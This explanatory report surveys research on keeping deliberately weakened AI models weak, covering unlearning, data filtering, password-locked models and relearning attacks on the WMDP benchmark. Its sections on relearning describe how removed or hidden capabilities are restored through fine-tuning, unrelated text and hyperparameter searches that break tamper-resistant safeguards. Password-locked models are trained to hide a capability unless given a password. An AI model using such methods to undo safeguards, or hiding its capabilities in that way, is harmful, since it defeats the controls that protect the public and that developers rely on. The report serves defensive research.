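# How reliably can a deliberately weakened AI model be kept weak?

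## What a weakened model is and how to tell whether it stays weak

A weakened variant of an AI model is a version that its developer has deliberately made less capable in some domain, such as biology or computer hacking, than it could have been. The full model is the version with that capability intact. Developers make both so that they can offer the weaker version to everyone and keep the stronger one for users they trust. Anthropic now does this at the top of the market, selling one underlying model in a public and a restricted version, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

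The split protects people only while the weak version stays weak. Its users can train it further, build tools around it or give it a stronger model's answers, and some of them will. It therefore matters how much of the missing capability comes back and what resources it takes to restore it. Both quantities need careful definitions because published studies measure them differently.

### Weights, training and access

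A language model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. The developer sets these numbers in pretraining, where a program runs through an enormous body of text, has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on comparatively little data.

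The mechanism is the same, but the cost is very different. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model can cost a tiny fraction of that, so a group that could never build a capable model may still be able to alter one.

What people can change in a model depends on the access its developer gives them, which Bengio and colleagues arrange on a scale. Near the closed end, users reach the model only through an application such as a chatbot. A programming interface, or API, lets users' own software send requests to the model, which still runs on servers the developer controls. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API using their own data, while the developer keeps the weights. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run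 it on their own hardware and change whatever they like.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

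### Ways to make a model weaker

The most thorough approach is never to teach the model the capability. Data filtering removes material on a subject before pretraining starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology material that could stand in for weapons knowledge, then trained several models from scratch on the remaining data. A developer who wants both a full model and a filtered one has to pretrain twice. Filtering also removes useful knowledge as well as harmful knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on its member AI developers' practices, gives the example of pathogen research, which helps with both vaccines and weapons.

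Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains the capability out of it. One simple technique reverses the usual training objective, so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. Unlearning takes far less compute than a second pretraining, and a developer can apply it to a copy of the full model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that "relatively modest effort" may reverse it.

A developer can also build a separate weaker model. It may be smaller, or it may come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers hope that if those outputs cover medical diagnosis but leave out weapons biology, the new model will have the same gap. The Forum lists this method as exploratory and considers it unclear how well it keeps harmful capabilities from being rebuilt.

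A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add safety classifiers, which are separate models that watch requests and answers and block some of them or, in Anthropic's case, pass them to a less capable model. The public then gets a weaker service, but the underlying model keeps its full capability. The Forum therefore counts classifiers as detection rather than as a method of limiting capability. The difference matters as soon as anyone else gets the weights, because a downloaded model runs without its classifiers. Casper and colleagues call it trivial to switch them off.

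### Ways the strength comes back

The direct way to restore a missing capability is to fine-tune the model on material from that domain. When the developer weakened the model through unlearning, this is called relearning, and it can restore knowledge that the fine-tuning data does not contain.

Scaffolding is software around a model (search, memory, other tools, repeated attempts) that raises what the model can do without changing its weights. A model that never learned a body of facts may still be able to work with them when a search tool supplies them, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. Distillation is as useful for undoing the weakness as for creating it, because someone can give the weakened model the missing capability by training it on a stronger model's answers.

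Which of these routes is open depends on the form of access.

| Access to the weakened variant | Scaffolding | Fine-tuning, relearning and distillation into it | Removing its safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own application | Barely: users can paste in text and retry by hand | No | No |
| API | Yes | No | No |
| API with fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, on data the developer can inspect and reject | No |
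| Open weights | Yes | Yes, unobserved | Yes |

Inspecting fine-tuning data can make tampering harder but can't rule it out. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have also demonstrated tampering through fine-tuning interfaces. The table covers only access to the weakened variant, but distillation also requires a stronger model to copy from, which may belong to another company with different rules.

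Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A developer can at most make the work laborious. Researchers call this tamper resistance, and it is a matter of degree.

### Refusing and being unable

A model can score low on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to refuse to answer. The two kinds of model can look alike from outside, but they behave very differently under fine-tuning because the one that refuses still has the knowledge.

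*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from a developer if the model possesses it but the developer does not know which prompt brings it out. It is hard to prove by prompting that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may always exist.

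That definition suits a model behind an API. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, and those are the ones that matter for a model with open weights.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a stricter standard. For example, unlearning has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 if the weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

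No one can check this directly on a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They take a set of facts that the developer has tried to remove, fine-tune the model on some of them, and test it on the rest, which can't be worked out from the facts in the training set. If the model now gets them right, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the unlearning had only hidden it.

A model that was never taught something may still be able to do it to some degree. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no check occurs. When shown a position with a check and judged only on how they ranked the legal replies, these models gave the top rank to the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. They had learned most of the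 judgement from the rest of chess, but they were much worse at telling which replies were legal.

### How much comes back

Suppose that a full model answers 60% of the questions on a biology test correctly, that its weakened variant answers 28%, and that the variant gets 53% after somebody fine-tunes it. (The numbers are invented.) The recovery fraction is the share of the gap between weakened variant and full model that has closed again:

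recovery fraction = (after − weakened) / (full − weakened) = (53 − 28) / (60 − 28) = 25/32 ≈ 78%

Deeb and Roger use a different measure, the "recovery rate", which divides the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. Their main finding is a recovery rate of at least 88%. In the invented example, if retraining leaves the original model at 60%, the recovery rate is 53/60, which is also 88%. So one study could report 78% and another 88% for the same event. A reader who compares published figures across the two measures will rank methods wrongly.

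The ratio of accuracies also overstates recovery at the low end. Before any fine-tuning, the variant in the example already has 28/60, or 47%, of the full model's accuracy, while its recovery fraction is zero. If the test is multiple choice with four options, a model with no relevant knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which gives a ratio of 42%.

The recovery fraction also has a weakness, because the full model's performance may change during the experiment. In one experiment, Marosi and Antal filtered most of the text about the programming language Rust out of a model's training data and later put it back. The share of the model's Rust programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%. The unfiltered model's share was 45% when the text was put back and 41% at the end, after further training on the same text. The recovery fraction is 70% measured against the first figure and 83% against the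 second, so researchers should report which one they used.

A bigger problem of interpretation is that fine-tuning on biology would teach some biology even to a model that had never been trained on the subject. To find out how much of the 25-point rise came from knowledge left in the weights, one needs a never-taught baseline, which is a comparison model trained without the target material and then given the same fine-tuning. If this baseline also started at 28% and climbed to 45%, the fine-tuning data would account for 17 of the 25 points, and only the remaining 8 would show that the unlearning left something behind.

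*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes a stricter version of the same comparison, using fine-tuning data that do not overlap with the content to be recovered. A model retrained without that content should therefore recover none of it, but unlearned models still tend to recover it.

Someone deciding whether to release the weights should worry about all 25 points, because a malicious user gets all of them, whatever their source. The 8 points matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the unlearning method actually removed knowledge. A method could pass that test perfectly and still leave a model that anyone can raise to 45%.

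### What it costs

A recovery fraction means little unless we know how much effort the recovery took. Recovery cost measures that effort as the data, training steps or computing needed to bring the capability back to a chosen level.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define recovery time formally in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. For a given set of examples of the target behaviour and a threshold ε for the model's average error on them, the recovery time is the smallest number of updates t after which the expected error is at or below ε. It is defined relative to an attacker, meaning a particular choice of which weights to train, by what algorithm and in steps of what size. A claim that holds against every attacker in some class has to hold against the fastest one, so a developer who reports that its own team needed a thousand steps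 has reported an upper limit on the number the fastest attacker would need.

Budgets differ widely between studies, which explains some apparent contradictions. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biology text, far more than earlier defences had withstood. Marosi and Antal calculate that this is 0.055% of the tokens used in pretraining. Their own filtered model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The two studies used different subjects and measures, but the second experiment also ran for much longer, so both results can be right.

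The number of retraining steps needs a baseline, just as the recovery fraction does. Deeb and Roger object that a step count alone cannot show whether knowledge was hidden or removed, because nobody knows how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need. An older measure, the Anamnesis Index, includes that comparison. *CovarNav* (2023) describes it as the number of steps the unlearned model needs to come close to the original accuracy, divided by the number needed by a model trained from scratch without the data. If the unlearned model takes 200 steps and the model trained from scratch takes 1,000, the index is 0.2. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that the target is "close to" the original accuracy because an unlearned model may regain most of its accuracy quickly and then take very long to regain the rest.

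An index near 1 suggests that the unlearning worked, and one far below 1 that information remained. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned the skill and lost it, starting from the same level of play. That gives a comparable ratio of 0.05 to 0.2.

Slow relearning is ambiguous evidence that information has been removed. An index well above 1 may mean that the unlearning has altered the weights so heavily that the model has trouble learning at all, and some defences aim to obstruct fine-tuning without removing any information. Conversely, Rosati and colleagues prove that removing the information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

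A baseline model that was never taught the material requires a second pretraining run. That is affordable for research models, but for a leading commercial model it would mean spending the largest part of the budget again. Researchers use substitutes, such as Deeb and Roger's split sets of facts, largely for this reason. None of these training tests measures what scaffolding would add. Greenblatt and colleagues list gains from tools among the things that fine-tuning cannot estimate, so users may get more out of a model than its score after fine-tuning suggests.

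### Weak compared with what

These measures all compare the variant with its own full model, but someone looking for help with something dangerous will compare it with whatever else is available. If a freely downloadable model already scores 55% on the invented biology test, restoring the variant to 53% gains that person nothing, however high the recovery fraction. Restoring it to 53% is a serious concern if the best public alternative scores only 30%.

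Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk, the extent to which a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The comparison changes quickly, since they estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. A capability worth withholding in January may be widely available by December, and withholding it then protects nobody and makes the model less useful to honest users.

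The same paper describes a problem with judging releases by marginal risk. Each release may add only a little to the existing risk, and so look acceptable, while the total keeps growing. A developer who always compares against the latest public model will be using a slightly higher baseline each time.

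## Capabilities hidden or unlearned after training

The cheapest way to make a weakened variant is to train the finished full model a little further, until it stops showing the unwanted capability. Researchers have spent several years trying to undo such changes. Most of their experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, which were modest then and are far behind the leading models now. The scores are out of date, but the methods are still in use, and researchers developing new ones in 2026 still compare them with the old ones.

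### When the capability is certainly still there

Experimenters can make sure that fine-tuning uncovers a capability, and does not simply teach it again, by hiding the capability themselves.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning in tiny models trained on artificial exercises. They trained one model to count the a's in a string of letters, then fine-tuned it to count the b's in strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting the a's as before and adding one. If it had seen few b-counting exercises in pretraining, it learned to do roughly that. It then failed at counting a's, as though it had lost the skill, but deleting between 5 and 15 of its neurons made its accuracy on that task rise again. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small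 addition to an intact capability a "wrapper".

Retraining on the original task also restored the ability to count a's, taking between 100 and 1,000 steps in the favourable cases and about 3,000 in the hardest. A model that had never learned to count a's needed 4,500 steps.

They repeated the comparison with small models that write children's stories. The full model could write stories with a plot twist, and fine-tuning discouraged it from doing so. The never-taught baseline had seen no stories with twists at all and produced one 12% of the time. In the two cases where fine-tuning had pushed the full model down to that same 12%, 30 steps of retraining raised the share to 44% and 56%, compared with 31% for the baseline. After 3,000 steps the baseline had caught up, at 81%. So the hidden capability gave a head start, and enough training erased the difference. (The published percentages are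 nearly all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per measurement, so the individual figures are rough.)

Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities in language models of about 7 billion weights by training each one to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these password-locked models on good answers to similar problems, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

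The effect also spread. Examples from one subject unlocked other subjects, often even when each subject had its own password.

Restoration failed, or stopped short, in several situations:

- The examples were poor. Models trained on answers from a weaker model overtook that model but stayed below their own hidden level.
- The examples came from a domain where the model had never been locked.
- There were no examples, only a signal for right and wrong, and the locked model started out so bad that it hardly ever produced a right answer to reward. This happened with mathematics.

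How hard a model was to unlock also depended on how it was locked. In a toy task, models trained with the lock from the start could still be unlocked, but this took 2 to 4 times as much data as unlocking models that were locked through fine-tuning.

A lock of this kind offers almost no protection against someone who has the weights and a handful of good answers to train the model on. The main constraint is finding those answers, which is easy for school mathematics but harder for tasks that no other model and few people can do.

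### The WMDP benchmark

Unlearning is supposed to work better than locking a capability, because it aims to remove the underlying knowledge. To test this on dangerous subjects, researchers needed questions that were safe to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided the set that nearly all later work uses. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, which specialists wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The paper describes 4,157 questions, but later studies use a version with 3,668.

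The questions test hazardous knowledge only by proxy. They cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of something hazardous, and reviewers removed any questions they considered sensitive. In biosecurity, they removed 122 questions and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions track hazardous knowledge. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, since it may know the facts and still be unable to put them together.

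Li, Pan and colleagues made their claim about closed models, whose users can send requests but cannot access the weights. They proposed that a developer serve the unlearned model to everyday users and the original to approved ones, such as virologists and security professionals. Most of the problems found later came from studies that gave users more access than just sending requests.

### How three unlearning methods work

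**Gradient difference** is the simplest of the three. The developer collects a forget set (text on the unwanted subject) and a retain set (text the model should go on handling well). Gradient difference raises the model's prediction error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, by minimising

loss = −(error on forget set) + α × (error on retain set)

The number α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving the rest of the model. With α at zero, only the first term remains and the method becomes gradient ascent, which tends to ruin the model's other capabilities as well.

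**RMU**, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. The developer picks a layer and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Training then pushes the activations at that layer towards a scaled random pattern on forget-set text, and keeps them close to the frozen copy's on retain-set text. As a result, the later layers receive noise when the forbidden subject comes up and normal signals otherwise.

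Li, Pan and colleagues described an early version, called CUT, which pushed the activations from "expert" towards "novice" instead of towards noise. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, it lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Overall accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it fell much more in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the unlearned material.

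**TAR**, or Tampering Attack Resistance, adds a rehearsal of the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train the model as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, which need not be durable.
2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the forbidden subject for 64 steps.
3. Measure how well the attacked model handles that subject, and work out which change to the weights before the attack would have left it less capable afterwards.
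4. Combine this with a change that preserves ordinary performance, apply both to the unattacked weights, and start again from step 2. They ran 750 rounds.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average over attacks of L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

where L is low when the attacked model is still ignorant and R is low when the unattacked model still works normally.

The choice of L mattered. An earlier idea was to maximize the attacker's error, but models trained that way produced an enormous error for the first few steps of the attack and then recovered quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words, and this eventually held up throughout the simulated attack.

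### Retraining on other facts

Li, Pan and colleagues took two early results as a sign that RMU's predecessor had removed the knowledge it targeted. They trained simple classifiers on the unlearned model's activations to see whether the right answers were still readable there, and the classifiers did barely better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer was still producing gibberish after more than seven hours.

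Fine-tuning, by contrast, recovered most of the unlearned knowledge. Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and a third method, which trains the model on wrong answers, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They kept only versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained subjects. Then they retrained each version on 628 of the facts it was meant to forget and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate was at least 88% for the dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions and a cleaned-up set of WMDP questions. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr-7B released by the inventors of RMU.

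The methods' attempt to spare the rest of the model does not fully explain why they failed. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and retraining still brought the forgotten dates back.

The exception is a set of invented birthdays. The model could not have seen these in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Gradient difference and the wrong-answer method held recovery below 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. RMU failed on this set too. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to remove for good. If so, any study that teaches a model facts in order to unlearn them will overstate how durable its method would be on knowledge absorbed in pretraining, such as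 real biology. Several popular benchmarks work this way.

### Harmless and unrelated text

A person trying to restore a dangerous capability may not have 628 facts from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how much unlearned knowledge public material could restore. In one test, they made a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, then fine-tuned it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. The unlearned model had answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After the fine-tuning, it answered "Hermione Granger".

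They did the same with WMDP, fine-tuning on general background from public articles, which was checked to contain no direct answer to any test question. They removed the four answer options from 70 questions, had the models write out their answers, and asked GPT-4 to grade them from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Three versions, each unlearned with a different method by training only a small set of added weights, scored between 1 and 1.67. Fine-tuning raised their scores to between 5.08 and 5.2, a recovery fraction of 83% to 85%. Results were similar when unlearning changed all the weights, and one such model went from 1.27 to 6.2 after fine-tuning.

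None of these models was compared with one that had never been taught the biology, so part of the gain could be ordinary learning from the background articles. A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues makes it less likely that ordinary learning explains the whole gain. They taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps of retraining, a model that had originally seen the pair seven times in each list produced "Mark" every time, while one that had seen it only once never did. Unlearning had lowered the probability of both names but left the link between them in place, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

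The result depends a good deal on how closely the text is related. In the same toy setting, English lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of cases, and gibberish did so in 9%.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train twice. They made the models unlearn particular images, after which the models classified about 50% of those images correctly. They then fine-tuned the models only on images they had not tried to remove. Accuracy on the unlearned images rose to nearly 100% with many different unlearning methods. A model trained from scratch without the unlearned images, then fine-tuned in the same way, stayed at 50%.

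This is the clearest relearning result, because the baseline rules out new learning. It is also the least relevant here, since recognising one particular picture is not much like knowing virology.

### Does tamper-resistant training last longer?

TAR was tested with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the TAR paper's biosecurity results for Llama-3-8B, with recovery fractions calculated from the paper's scores. LLMU is an unlearning method of the same family as gradient difference.

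| Version | Accuracy on other subjects | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attacks | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | – |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |

A different laboratory, using a different test, got about as bad a result for RMU as Deeb and Roger did. TAR looks far better, but it lowered accuracy on everything else by 12.6 percentage points in this case and by an average of 10.6 points over the three WMDP subjects, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

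The last column can also mislead because it averages over attacks, whereas someone who wants the capability back will try several kinds of fine-tuning and keep the best result. An average of 35.2% over 26 attacks could mean that all of them reached about 35%, or that 20 left the model at 28% while six reached 59%. The second is closer to the truth. Tamirisa and colleagues report scores near guessing for nearly all attacks, but uneven protection against certain kinds of fine-tuning that differ from those they trained against. They expected later work to patch these gaps one by one.

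Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful text into noise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. As Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, small differences in hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as step size) can remove even safeguards whose makers call them tamper-resistant. Deeb and Roger similarly got the same accuracy from a model protected with RepNoise as from the original, after a wide search over settings.

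The 17% in the table is therefore best read as the average result of one team's attempts in 2024, and another team's results could differ.

### Why so little training is enough

The usual explanation is geometrical. It treats each possible setting of a model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and the model's error as the height of the ground at that point. Training moves the weights downhill. Pretraining moves them a very long way, to a low region where the model is good at many things, including biology. Unlearning then moves them a short distance, to a point where the error on biology is high. The low region is still close, so nearly any further training that makes the model better at language in general may move the weights back there.

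Siddiqui and colleagues found two measurements that predict how well an unlearned model resists relearning. The first is the distance between the original and unlearned weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The second is linear mode connectivity, which tests whether error stays low when the two sets of weights are mixed in varying proportions. The natural interpretation is that relearning is easier when the two sets of weights are close together and error stays low between them. Siddiqui and colleagues used these properties to build methods that make relearning harder.

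Other results fit the idea that weakening is harder to undo when it changes the model's weights more. Jain and colleagues could undo a wrapper by deleting a few neurons, so the change must have been small. CUT updated the weights of only three layers. Greenblatt and colleagues needed more data to unlock a model that had been locked from the start of training, and Hu and colleagues found that keywords were harder to recover the further unlearning had moved a model from its original state. If this idea is right, it makes sense to move the weights further. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes repeatedly blending the model's weights with random ones, in effect pulling it back towards its untrained state. Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one is another way to move further from the original weights.

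One of Deeb and Roger's results fits less well. They increased the strength of RMU until the model was useless, which presumably moved its weights a long way, yet a little training still recovered the dates. Moving the weights in some directions may not make knowledge harder to recover.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, put the emphasis on slope instead of distance. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Unlearning methods control how high the model stands at the moment of release. They do nothing about how steep the ground is there. For one small training step of size η, Li, Wang and colleagues show that the gain in the forbidden capability is at most

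η × L × (size of the gradient in the directions that affect the capability)

plus a remainder that shrinks with η². L is a constant that limits how sharply the capability can respond to the weights. Two models can therefore give identical answers on the day of release and relearn at very different speeds. No test that only asks questions will tell them apart.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

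Most of the recovery figures above come from multiple-choice tests. The scoring program usually picks whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write an answer. Even a model that can only produce nonsense will get a score this way, and a slight shift in the probabilities can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had been unlearned with RMU. This easily restored its multiple-choice score, but they could not get it to complete sentences on the same subject.

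A small probing experiment from 2026 tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through six unlearning methods. The original model scored 73.2% on the biosecurity questions. Fine-tuning the unlearned versions on school mathematics raised all six scores, but by very different amounts. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, recovering 92% of the accuracy it had lost, while another version gained only 5 points. The gradient-difference version also gained about 30 points on general subjects, so the fine-tuning had mostly repaired general damage to the model. Another version still wrote incoherent text after its biosecurity score had risen by 17 points.

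A different intervention, editing the models' internal activations, had also raised their scores. The experimenter then read the explanations two of the edited models wrote for a sample of questions where the chosen letter had changed from wrong to right. Only 40% of the explanations from the RMU version supported its answer, and 47% of those from a variant of RMU. The others contradicted the answer, made no sense or were unrelated to it.

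Halving all the recovery figures on this basis would probably overcorrect. Even when the same models answered a question correctly both before and after the edit, their explanations held up only 60% to 63% of the time. Much of the incoherence was damage from the unlearning, which more fine-tuning might well repair. The samples were also small, and when Hu and colleagues graded written answers, they found recovery of more than 80% for methods other than RMU. Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how useful a model is just after a light intervention, especially with RMU, but this does not account for relearning in general.

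The scores reported for unlearning methods have the same weakness. A drop to 28% on a multiple-choice test cannot show whether unlearning removed the model's knowledge of the subject or only made the model malfunction when the subject comes up.

### Newer methods

Gradient sealing, published in September 2026 by Li, Wang and colleagues, tries to shrink the gradients that further training would use to restore a forbidden capability. The layers of current language models contain many small gates whose output barely changes when their input is strongly negative. In that flat range the gradient is close to zero, which gives training little signal. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and notes which gates open further as it learns. The developer then trains the original model to hold those gates in the flat range, while also suppressing forbidden answers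 and preserving normal ones.

Sealing is only partial in practice. In one model, the average slope at the selected gates fell by about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on text the model was supposed to keep handling well.

On WMDP's biosecurity questions, Zephyr-7B with gradient sealing scored 34.1% after 125 steps of fine-tuning on documents that the defender had not used, against 65.4% for the undefended model. But plain RMU scored 34.8%, and all nine defences ended up at 40% or below. RMU also did slightly better than sealing on another measure, the highest score that an attacker reached while keeping the model useful. Yet in 2024 Deeb and Roger restored most of the performance that RMU had removed from the same model. The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuning in this test was too mild to break any of the defences. The test doesn't show whether sealing would survive an attack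 that defeats RMU.

The other tests use facts about invented authors that the models had never learned, so they measure whether sealing can stop a model from learning something new. Across six models, sealing ranked first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons, though often by small margins. With Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, sealing made no difference when the attacker and defender used different facts about the same authors. The attacker's extraction score was 92.9 out of 100, compared with 90.9 with no defence. The score fell to 45.1 when the defender had trained on exactly the facts the attacker would use, which a real defender will not know.

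Gradient sealing comes with a clear explanation of why older methods fail, and it has had some success with smaller models. But nobody has yet tested it with the kind of broad search over settings that overturned the claims for TAR and RepNoise. Until someone does, nobody should rely on it to keep a released model weak.

### What relearning experiments cannot settle

These experiments can show that unlearning failed much more reliably than they can show that it worked. If retraining doesn't bring the answers back, the experimenter may just have used the wrong settings. Deeb and Roger also point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't recover the others even though they were all still there.

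Their test also needs facts that are independent of one another. A researcher can hide the date of one event and test whether teaching the model another date brings it back. The ability to write software can't be divided this way, because practicing one part also improves the rest. In hacking and much laboratory work, the danger comes at least as much from skill as from facts, and there is less evidence about hiding skills. The experiments with password-locked models did include coding, but those models were designed to retain the full skill. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they had trained their models to be good at the hidden task shortly before locking it, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover.

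The experiments also didn't cover much larger models. The largest model to which Li, Pan and colleagues applied unlearning had 34 billion weights, and nearly all the relearning experiments used models with 9 billion or fewer. Unlearning might be harder in a much larger model because knowledge is stored more redundantly, or easier because there is more room to separate one subject from another. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

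None of these studies compared its biology results with those of a model that was never taught the biology, so how much of each recovery came from leftover knowledge remains uncertain. Measuring this requires pretraining a language model on data that excludes the biology.

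## Capabilities kept out by filtering the training data

A model trained on filtered data is close to one that was never taught the capability, apart from whatever slipped past the filter, so it provides the comparison that the unlearning studies lacked. It is also a good candidate for a weakened model that stays weak, because its weights contain much less that could be recovered.

Several teams trained models on filtered data in 2025 and 2026. In most of their comparisons, restoring the missing capability took more training for a filtered model than for an unlearned one, but their estimates of how much more differ enormously. In the two cases where someone calculated the price of restoring a filtered model, it was less than $100.

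### Choosing what to remove

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology that accompany the WMDP test. They then searched the pretraining data for those terms and kept documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, without further checks. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples checked the remaining 8% and removed those that probably concerned the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, because word searches take little computing and the classifier checked only a small share of the documents.

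The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used as many tokens for the filtered models as for the unfiltered one, so the filtered models missed certain content without getting less training.

Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of a web page on hydroponic gardening that mentions E. coli and salmonella. Deleting the page also removes the text about gardening. Keeping it leaves a little medical text in the training data, and even small amounts can matter. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

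Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to it. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never saw it.

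No large body of text had every medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, many with a recognisable topic. They labelled tokens that strongly activated medical features as medical, then trained a small classifier on those labels to find medical tokens in the whole pretraining corpus. Filtering became much less effective when they flipped some labels at random, and the first few errors did the most harm. A developer can compensate for classifier errors by removing more text than seems necessary, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

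It is also hard to tell in advance which classifier will work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers compared six. The best at separating harmful from harmless documents was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they added it as a second check to a smaller classifier and pretrained a model on the filtered data, that model's score on weapons-related questions rose slightly. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones they used to test the classifiers. The only reliable test of a filter may be to train a model on the data it lets through, which is expensive.

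### How ignorant the filtered models are

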